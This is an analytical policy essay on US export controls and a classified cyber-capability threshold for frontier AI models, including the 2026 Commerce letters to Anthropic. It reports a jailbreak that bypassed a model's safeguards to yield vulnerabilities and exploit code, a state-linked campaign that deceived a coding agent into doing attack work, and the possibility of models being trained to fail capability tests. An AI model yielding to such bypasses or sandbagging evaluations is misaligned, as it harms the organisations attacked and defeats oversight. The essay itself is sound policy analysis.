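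The AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, mostly concerned advanced chips, but it also created ECCN 4E091, a control-list entry for model weights. The entry covered what BIS called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". A model is closed-weight if its developer does not publish the weights. According to the law-firm alert *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, the entry applied to models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, and exporters needed a license to export the weights to any destination unless an exception applied.

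The conditions depended on where the recipient had its headquarters (BIS, 2025). Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 listed allies, including France, Japan and Taiwan, could receive weights without a license if they were located outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries and stored the weights in a facility that met detailed security standards. BIS would presume that it should refuse license applications for all other recipients. A French company could therefore have received a controlled model's weights under the exception, while a Polish company would have faced a presumed refusal, although both countries belong to the European Union and NATO.

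The rule was less strict about foreign staff. It did not require a license for deemed exports to permanent employees of companies from the listed countries, so a Polish engineer at a Californian AI company could have worked on weights that a company in Warsaw could not have obtained. The rule also did not restrict hosted access. Under its conditions for approved data-centre operators, offering a model through a programming interface was not prohibited.

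A license requirement for American weights would have had an obvious gap, since a developer could train its model abroad. BIS closed the gap with a foreign direct product rule, a provision that extends US export law to foreign goods made with American technology or equipment. Suppose a Brazilian company trained a closed model above the threshold in its own data centre in São Paulo:

1. The data centre would almost certainly use advanced chips that were already subject to the EAR, even if a factory in Taiwan had made them.
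2. The rule treated the data centre as the plant that produced the weights, and the chips brought that plant under US law.
3. The weights therefore became subject to the EAR, although no American had touched them.
4. The Brazilian company would have needed a license from BIS to send them to another country, or to hand them to another company in Brazil.

The provision expressly included foreign weights that someone had fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose) or quantized (stored with less precise numbers so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run), so neither change would have exempted them.

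BIS also warned cloud companies that if a customer from outside the listed countries rented computers to train a model above the threshold, they should ask whether the customer planned to export the model. A company that did not ask risked helping the customer break the law.

### Published weights and a threshold that could rise

ECCN 4E091 did not cover published weights, which the EAR defines as weights made available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. The conditions for data-centre operators likewise did not prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". A developer would have needed a license to send its closed weights to one customer in Warsaw, but not to post them online for anyone to download, including people in China and Iran.

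A decent argument for the exclusion is that a license requirement achieves little once anyone can download an equally good model, and it costs American companies sales. BIS extended this reasoning by letting published models raise the threshold for closed ones. The entry excluded any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to train one as capable as the best published model, according to "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". If somebody had published a model that needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and nobody could match it with fewer, closed models trained with fewer operations than that would have dropped out of the entry. The publisher's nationality made no difference, so a Chinese company's release could have freed an American company's weights from control.

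This part of the rule would have been hard to apply. BIS refers to an "aggregate" of benchmarks in one provision and an "average" in another, which could give different rankings. It is also unclear how many operations a given level of ability "needs", since developers keep finding ways to reach it with fewer. Companies could classify their own models or ask BIS to confirm the result. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's account of the rule, adds that they could rely on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy.

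The rule also had to deal with companies that took a published model, trained it further and kept the result private. As ArentFox Schiff explains the formula, such a company stayed outside 4E091 unless its additional training exceeded the higher of two amounts. One was 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The other was 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model. If C is the number of operations behind that model, then:

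allowance = the larger of 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 0.25 × C

The table applies the formula to companies that start from the most advanced open model of the day. The figures are invented.

| Operations behind the open model (C) | 25% of C | Allowance | Further training | Total | Covered by 4E091? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁶ | No |
| 8 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
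| 4 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 4.9 × 10²⁶ | No |
| 4 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 5.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

In the top row, the finished model reaches the 10²⁶ threshold but stays outside the entry because most of its training took place before publication. A company that trained a closed model from scratch with the same total would have needed a license to export it. In the third row, the private model has used nearly five times that threshold and also stays outside the entry. A condition for closed models, separate from the allowance for open ones, also used the 25% figure. It let approved data-centre operators fine-tune a controlled model if they used no more than 25% of its original training operations.

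The formula did not depend on the purpose of the further training. The company in the top row could have used all its 2 × 10²⁵ operations to reward the model for breaking into networks.

### Why the count is a poor guide to cyber skill

The law firm Perkins Coie reports that BIS considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. Measuring compute has some advantages over testing a model. A developer can estimate compute before spending any money, from the number of chips and the length of the run. The figure does not depend on the testers' skill, and a model cannot lower it by performing badly on purpose. It also avoids a problem with AISI's narrow tasks, which became too easy for the newest models. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and Mythos Preview's skill with exploits seems to come largely from its general ability with code.

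Developers have become much better at getting capability out of each operation. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, because it involves computing a prediction and then working backwards to correct the model. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model of 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the total Meta gave.

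DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its V3 model in December 2024, less than three weeks before the Diffusion Rule took effect. V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to process each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of Llama's total and about a thirtieth of the threshold. In DeepSeek's published results, V3 still equalled or beat Llama on most general benchmarks.

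Post-training, the further training that follows a model's main run, weakens the link between size and skill even more. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3 further to reason through problems. The reported rating on Codeforces, a site for competitive programming, rose from 1,134 for V3 to 2,029 for R1. DeepSeek later put the cost of the further training at about $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for V3's main run. Neither figure includes research costs. These are the company's own numbers, and programming contests don't measure skill at cyberattacks, but the results show how much a model's skill with code can change while its operation count barely rises. The Diffusion Rule allowed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations for further training, more than seven times what V3's main run had used.

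The count also stops when training ends, but a model's results in AISI's tests depended partly on how many tokens it could use. A user who pays for more attempts or connects the model to better hacking tools can get stronger results from the same weights. A provider's safeguards reduce what users can get from the model, and they do not change the count either.

More recent evidence on open-weight models weakens the case for the 2025 rule. The Chinese open-weight models that AISI tested were only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, and ECCN 4E091 would not have covered their published weights, whatever their size. A control on closed weights would therefore have given fairly little protection against a state or criminal group willing to wait half a year. It might have helped more against a newly discovered method of attack, because a few months could be enough to repair the most exposed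 systems.

An operation count could also cover models with little cyber capability. A company might use 10²⁶ operations to train a model on video or weather records, and the entry would have covered the model's closed weights even if the model could not write code. Under the 2023 order, this kind of mistake led to an unnecessary report. Under the Diffusion Rule, it could have stopped the company from selling to a customer in Poland or India. A rough proxy is easier to defend as a basis for requiring reports than for restricting exports.

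### An entry that BIS never enforced

The Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule.

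The objections that led the Trump administration to rescind the rule were mainly about chips. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* describes opposition from Nvidia, Advanced Micro Devices and many of the countries that faced limits on chip purchases. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate hearing that the rule had sent 120 nations the message that they could not necessarily count on the United States for AI. Officials seem to have dropped the control on model weights because it was in the same rule, not because they had found operation counts to be a bad measure.

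ECCN 4E091 remained in the regulations for another 18 months because a press release does not amend them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says it was unclear during that period which parts of the Diffusion Rule were still valid. When Commerce sent its letters to Anthropic in June 2026, the control list still had an entry for the weights of large closed models, but BIS had told its officials to ignore the rule that created it.

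BIS removed the entry on 19 November 2026. Its interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, which it says had "never been enforced". The interim rule also restricts foreign data centres from supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS also removed the foreign direct product rule for weights and the exception for allied countries. BIS kept some chip provisions. Morrison Foerster notes that the separate foreign direct product rule for advanced computing items still applies worldwide.

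Without 4E091, the weights of a closed frontier model would presumably be EAR99 unless another entry described them, so a company could send them to most countries without a license. Removing 4E091 also weakens the argument that weights cannot be software under the intrusion-software entries, because the best evidence for that argument was that 4E091 classed them as technology. By then the government had already moved to a different kind of threshold in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which relies on a classified measure of cyber capability.

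## The classified threshold for "covered frontier models"

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, identifies dangerous models by their score on a test, regardless of the computing power used to train them. The test and the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" are both secret. Because the test measures only cyber capability, the order is the most direct attempt in US policy to single out models for their skill at hacking. The threshold is hard to check because only officials and perhaps a few companies know what it is.

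Most of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns defence. Agencies must secure federal networks, and the Treasury must form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Another section directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Section 3 contains the rules for the models.

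### What section 3 orders

Trump gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to build the system. The War Department was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, and Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks.

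The departments had to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to assess "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and settle the threshold for designating a model. They also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. For a company that takes part, the process should go roughly like this:

1. While it is still developing a model, the company asks the government whether the model meets the threshold.
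2. The Director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other War Department officials.
3. If the model is covered, the company gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply.
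4. The company and the government together select the trusted partners who will get early access.

The 30 days count back from the release to partners, which may come long before the public launch. If a company planned to release a model to banks and hospitals on 1 September and to everyone else on 1 October, the government could have access from 2 August, two months before the public. The order does not set how long partners can have access before the public does.

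Models designated as risky enough for the NSA to examine may also be provided as security tools. Section 2 tells Homeland Security to help agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get such tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Its examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

Section 3 ends with a provision that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. A company can ignore the process without penalty under the order. The order also creates no legal rights against the government, so a company that disagreed with a designation could not use the order to challenge it in court.

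### What counts as "advanced"

The order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities" or "trusted partner", and it defines a "covered frontier model" only as one that meets the classified threshold. President Biden's 2023 order was more specific, naming the automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities as the ability of concern.

The executive order is a little unclear about what the Director of the NSA decides. The sentence giving the director "such a determination" comes right after a clause about determining the threshold, so the phrase could refer to setting the threshold, designating individual models, or both. Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, takes it to mean designating models, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*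 (2026) takes it to mean both.

AISI's results show how much depends on the missing details. If the threshold were finishing The Last Ones in at least half of ten attempts, it would cover the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded six times, but not GPT-5.5, which succeeded three times. If one success were enough, both would be covered. Chance could also affect the result, since a model with a true success rate of 50% would succeed fewer than five times in ten attempts about 38% of the time.

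The drafters also did not specify whether the agencies should test a model with its safeguards on or off, or how many tokens it may use. The reference to models "under development" perhaps suggests testing without safeguards, since a company may not have finished building them at that stage.

If models keep improving at the pace AISI has measured, a fixed threshold would not stay useful for long. A threshold that only Mythos Preview met in April 2026 might cover most new frontier models by the following spring. The order tells the agencies to "develop and maintain" the benchmark, so they can presumably raise the threshold. But if they keep raising it, a model could stop meeting the definition because other models had improved, even though it was still just as useful to an attacker.

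Some dangerous models could fall outside the process. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wants the designation to take account of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and of a model's ability to do AI research on its own. His colleague Joe O'Brien is concerned about models that companies keep for internal use, sometimes because they are too risky to sell. Section 3 would let a company submit such a model, but the 30-day window is counted back from a planned release to partners, so it could not be set for a model with no planned release.

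### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and other figures in the technology industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Sacks objected in particular to an earlier draft's 90-day timeline for companies to submit their models (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order*). Officials had also discussed making government approval mandatory.

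The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, calls the cut to 30 days the most significant change in the final version and describes it as a compromise between the administration's national-security and anti-regulation factions. The dispute seems to have changed little of the wording on capability. Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May.

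Sacks argued on X that the shorter period lets American labs comply "without delaying new model releases". That is plausible if a company has its model ready a month before launch anyway. Bearman would prefer longer windows, because outside evaluators already struggle to reach firm conclusions in the time companies give them.

AISI's experience partly supports both of them. GPT-6.2 Astra typically finished Zero Energy in under a day, so a month is plenty to run an existing test. But AISI spent months building that range, and the newest models solved it almost immediately. Thirty days will be enough only if the NSA keeps its benchmark hard enough for new models.

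### The "step-change" reading

Soon after the signing, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy posted on X that the government was not overseeing all new models. Sacks went further in a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, writing that people in the discussions had agreed to apply the order only to "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". He gave Mythos as an example of a step-change and the move from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 as an example of an update that would not count.

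The order does not contain these words. They are decent evidence of what some people close to the order intended, but Sacks had left his post by then, and his reading does not bind the Director of the NSA.

A rule that compared each model with the previous version would also be awkward to apply, because small improvements add up. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a company that releases an update every two months would increase that length by about a third each time. None of those updates would look like Mythos, but after a year the company's model could handle tasks nearly six times as long, and the rule might never have applied to it. A threshold set at a fixed level of skill would capture this gradual improvement.

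The NSA appears to want much wider access, covering all AI models. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director spoke about the testing programme on 27 August but would not name the participating companies. Access to all models does not strictly contradict Sacks, since the agency cannot know that a model falls below the threshold until it has tested it. But a company that has to submit every version to find out which ones count would see little difference between the two positions.

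### A finished framework that stayed private

On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry representatives would discuss it the next day, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the framework itself is unclassified, but the White House did not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

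The White House previewed the framework with a select group of technology companies in August and generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its conversations, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). In early September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act to enforce a request for the framework and the legal authority behind it. The Act's exemption for classified information should not cover an unclassified document, but the government might still rely on other exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information.

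At least one submission is publicly known. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios in September that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and that the process was "productive". Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or reveal who took part, as CBS News notes in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It is unclear from Altman's remark whether the NSA designated Astra, how the model scored, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

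In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework has evidently not stopped all such sharing, since AISI, a British government body, was able to test both Astra models.

News reports up to early December 2026 do not appear to mention publication of the framework, a named covered model or a change in the threshold. The administration's visible activity had moved to a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six AI companies signed it on 29 September, committing to safety policies, audits and third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to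 set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors will examine the companies' own controls, which has no obvious bearing on how the NSA tests models.

Meanwhile the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the nearest American counterpart to AISI, had stopped publishing its research. Its reports would have given outsiders something to compare with the classified results. Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

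### How voluntary the process is

How much the secrecy matters depends largely on whether companies are free to refuse. If they are, a company that distrusts the threshold can launch its model without asking. But if a company could lose its product by refusing, the threshold works more like a secret law.

On 26 June OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of launching it openly as planned, saying the government had asked it to. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, presents this as proof that the framework is voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). It argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, whose models became unavailable to the public after the Commerce Department's export-control letters of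 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order.

*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, reaches much the same conclusion. Its author had predicted on the day of the signing that the order would create an involuntary approval system.

The timing of the GPT-5.6 episode partly supports the critics and partly complicates their case. The government asked OpenAI to limit the launch more than a month before finishing the framework, so the request cannot have come from the process described in section 3. It looks more like ordinary pressure from officials, which the framework may formalise or even restrain. OpenAI also launched the model broadly within two weeks, well inside the 30 days.

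The Center for American Progress calls the letters to Anthropic "a stark contradiction" of the order's promise about licensing. That is a fair description of the politics, but the legal text is narrower. Section 3 only disclaims authority for a licensing system under that section, and the order's general provisions preserve departments' existing powers. The Commerce Department could therefore require a license for a model under the EAR without breaching the order.

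### What secrecy protects

The White House has not publicly explained why it is withholding the framework and did not respond to CBS News' requests for comment. There are reasonable arguments for keeping at least the test secret.

A realistic hacking test contains a lot of hacking knowledge. If the NSA tests whether models can find unreported flaws, its answer key is a list of zero-days. Even a description of the tasks could reveal to a foreign intelligence service which attacks the agency worries about and which systems it thinks are weak. The Congressional Research Service also warns that federal systems holding sensitive model details and cyber threat data could become targets.

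A public test could also produce misleading scores. Published tasks tend to end up in training data, and a model may then score well only because it remembers the answers. A company that wanted to avoid designation could train its model to fail the known tasks while leaving its other skills intact. That risk is smaller in a voluntary system, where the company can decline to submit the model.

Both arguments are strong for keeping the tasks secret, weaker for the threshold and very weak for the framework. AISI has described what a model must do to complete Zero Energy and reported how many runs succeeded, without publishing the test itself. The NSA could presumably announce that a covered model is one that can take over a defended company network without human help, and keep the network's design secret.

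A coalition of more than two dozen groups made a similar distinction in a letter to Trump on 9 September. The coalition, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, conceded that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The signatories ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative group Americans for Prosperity.

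### What outsiders cannot check

A customer who loses access to a model cannot tell whether a designation was the reason. Outsiders also disagree about what the label means. The Center for American Progress describes covered models as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed today's best, but the order's test concerns only cyber capability, so a model that excels at law and medicine could still fall below the NSA's threshold.

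*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) also argues that the secrecy favours the biggest companies over small developers, because the biggest companies have seen the framework and can plan their launches around it. The order assumes that a company releases a model in stages, first to the government, then to trusted partners, then to everyone. A developer that publishes its model's weights skips the middle stage and cannot withdraw them afterwards, so it has more reason than most to want to know beforehand whether its model is covered.

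The Federation of American Scientists objects that the Director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside has the access needed to catch a mistake. The director must consult other officials, who might notice one, but they all work for the same president.

Nobody has published criteria for choosing trusted partners either, so a regional bank that wants early access to repair its systems cannot find out how to qualify. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical in which the administration secretly gives early access to the Republican National Committee before an election and refuses it to the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but published criteria would make it much easier to detect.

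### Independent assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are non-profit research organisations that work mainly for the government. The federation's candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by the non-profit MITRE. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and do not depend on money from AI developers.

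Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. This arrangement is based on FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. The extra step would take time and money, but the Federation of American Scientists considers the cost manageable because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts.

The plan would probably catch technical mistakes, such as a benchmark that gives a model too few tokens to show what it can do. It would do less to make the testing independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint the assessors and already pays several of them. The assessors' findings would presumably stay classified, so customers and small developers would learn nothing new. Bearman's proposal is broader. He wants standards that would let qualified third parties in general test the models. That would bring in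 more independent people, but the government would have to give them security clearances or a less sensitive test.

The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards body, to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. This seems the easier half of the plan, because publishing a rule that, for example, a water utility qualifies if it serves a certain number of people would reveal nothing about the benchmark.

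The Center for American Progress wants Congress to pass a law instead that would let a president temporarily restrict a model. The law would require disclosure and might let Congress override a restriction. It would also let companies challenge restrictions in court, which the order does not allow. Passing a law would take much longer than publishing the existing framework, which the White House could do without declassifying anything.

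## The Commerce Department's letters to Anthropic in June 2026

Executive Order 14409 asked AI companies to cooperate voluntarily. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic requiring a license for two of its models. His letter of 26 June exempted some users of one model, and his letter of 30 June withdrew the requirement. None of the letters appeared in the Federal Register, according to the National Law Review, a legal news site. The public knows them mainly through journalists who obtained copies and lawyers who analysed them.

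### Two products built on one model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. It said Fable 5 gave attackers no such advantage because its safeguards blocked those abilities.

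Anthropic and the US government were already in dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national-security blacklist, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials had still worked with Anthropic to test Fable 5 before its release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that they had approved it.

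An administration official gave a different account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release of the models and sent the letter when that failed. Both accounts could be true if different officials dealt with the company, but neither source is named.

The immediate cause was a report of a jailbreak. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

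### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. Lutnick told the company to apply for a license before any export, re-export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) sets out the transactions this covered:

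- sending or taking a model out of the United States, for instance by copying its weights to a data centre in Ireland;
- sending it from one foreign country to another;
- passing it on within one foreign country, for instance from one French company to another;
- releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States, including a member of Anthropic's own staff.

Each license had to be "individually validated", so Anthropic would have had to file applications through BIS's online system and wait for decisions. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

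Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. Export lawyers call it diversion when an item ends up with someone who should not have it. His wording closely follows one of the two legal provisions he cited, which deals with military intelligence.

He did not give the facts behind this conclusion. Bloomberg reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, and Anthropic said it had received no specific details of the concern. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Press accounts mention no test score, computing-power figure or description of what the models could do to a network.

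In effect, the letter defined the dangerous models by name. It therefore did not apply to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although AISI had seen that model complete a 32-step network attack in May. Anthropic also could not tell from the letter how much weaker, or how much better protected, a model would have to be to be exempt from the requirement.

The wording left it slightly unclear which models were covered. One passage refers to "the Mythos or Fable models", which could include the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, while another names only Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic evidently took the narrower reading, because it said that access to all its other models would continue.

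### Why Americans lost access too

As written, the license requirement did not stop Anthropic from serving citizens, permanent residents or American companies in the United States. But Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

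Suppose a small software company in Ohio has nine American engineers and one Indian engineer on a work visa, all sharing a subscription. The provider sees requests from an Ohio company and does not know who is typing. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not stop the Indian engineer, who is in Ohio. Anthropic could have asked every customer for proof of citizenship or residency, but it could not have done so in one evening, and the threat of criminal penalties made guessing dangerous.

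The letter's license requirement also applied regardless of what a user wanted to do with the model. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5, a general-purpose product, to hundreds of millions of people, and the requirement covered a foreign student asking for help with an essay as well as a foreign intelligence officer.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 gave grounds for the fear of diversion. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how a group that the company attributed to the Chinese state deceived Anthropic's coding agent into doing most of the tactical work of attacks on about 30 organisations. A few of the attacks succeeded. The attackers could use the model as customers, so they did not need to steal its weights.

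That case also helps explain why Commerce might want a license requirement for every country. A Chinese agency could open an account through a company in Canada, and a rule that covered only China would miss it. But the requirement had a major drawback, because it also shut out every genuine Canadian customer. Mayer Brown accepts that the fear of foreign military intelligence had some factual basis in the public record, given the models' reported offensive capabilities, but it calls using that reason to justify a worldwide license requirement "without precedent".

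The official who spoke to Axios also said the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national-security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This is a sensible reason to delay a powerful hacking tool, but it applies to American attackers as well as foreign ones. An export control could keep the models from both only because Anthropic was unable to separate American users from foreign ones and had to shut the models down completely.

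The main factual dispute was about what Amazon's researchers had obtained. Mayer Brown, summarising public reports, says that a US company warned officials of a method that gave access to the model's unrestricted cyber capabilities, including finding zero-days and writing working exploits. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of 12 June, described a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

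Anthropic later tried to reproduce Amazon's results with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also demonstrate how to exploit the single flaw. Anthropic concluded that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work, which Fable 5's safeguards had blocked out of caution.

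Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. They are still fairly persuasive about the demonstration itself, since an attacker gains nothing by getting it from Fable 5 if Haiku 4.5 can write the same one. They are less informative about whether someone could have used the same weakness to get more out of Fable 5. Anthropic said the technique exposed no Mythos-level capability, and the Commerce Department has not published evidence to the contrary. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

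Anthropic also argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, the same standard would halt "all new model deployments for all frontier model providers", because, it said, every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. The government could reasonably reply that a small gap in the safeguards matters more when the model is better at hacking, but Lutnick did not make this distinction in the parts of his letter that became public. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law.

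### The open letter and the users abroad

On Sunday 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. They supported Anthropic's position and asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Their view deserves some weight because their companies are potential targets of the attacks that worried officials. It is unclear whether the signatories had seen Amazon's report.

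Defenders had practical reasons to want the models back. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July. The figure comes from Anthropic's survey of its partners, and it does not measure how much work the shutdown prevented, since the partners may have kept using Claude Mythos Preview.

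Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but as part of the British government it was presumably a foreign person under the letter, as a Chinese agency would be. The European Commission said that the controls "should not be discriminatory". At a lunch with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI during that week's G7 summit in France, President Macron said that the United States would harm its own AI companies if it could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next.

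Commercial contracts offered these customers little help. According to Spencer Fane, the 18-day suspension was longer than the brief outages for which providers usually give credits, but shorter than the kind of failure that might let a customer end the contract. The firm advises customers to negotiate terms for shutdowns caused by government action, including help with moving to another model.

Some American politicians feared that customers would switch to Chinese models. In the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), five senators wrote that allies might question whether American systems would be available when they needed them. They noted that the share price of a Chinese AI company had roughly doubled after the suspension. This is weak evidence, because share prices respond to many things, but the incentive they described is real, since a company that downloads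 an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the US government decides.

Switching from American models to Moonshot's also meant giving up less capability than before. In July, AISI and the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's newer open-weight model, on The Last Ones. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

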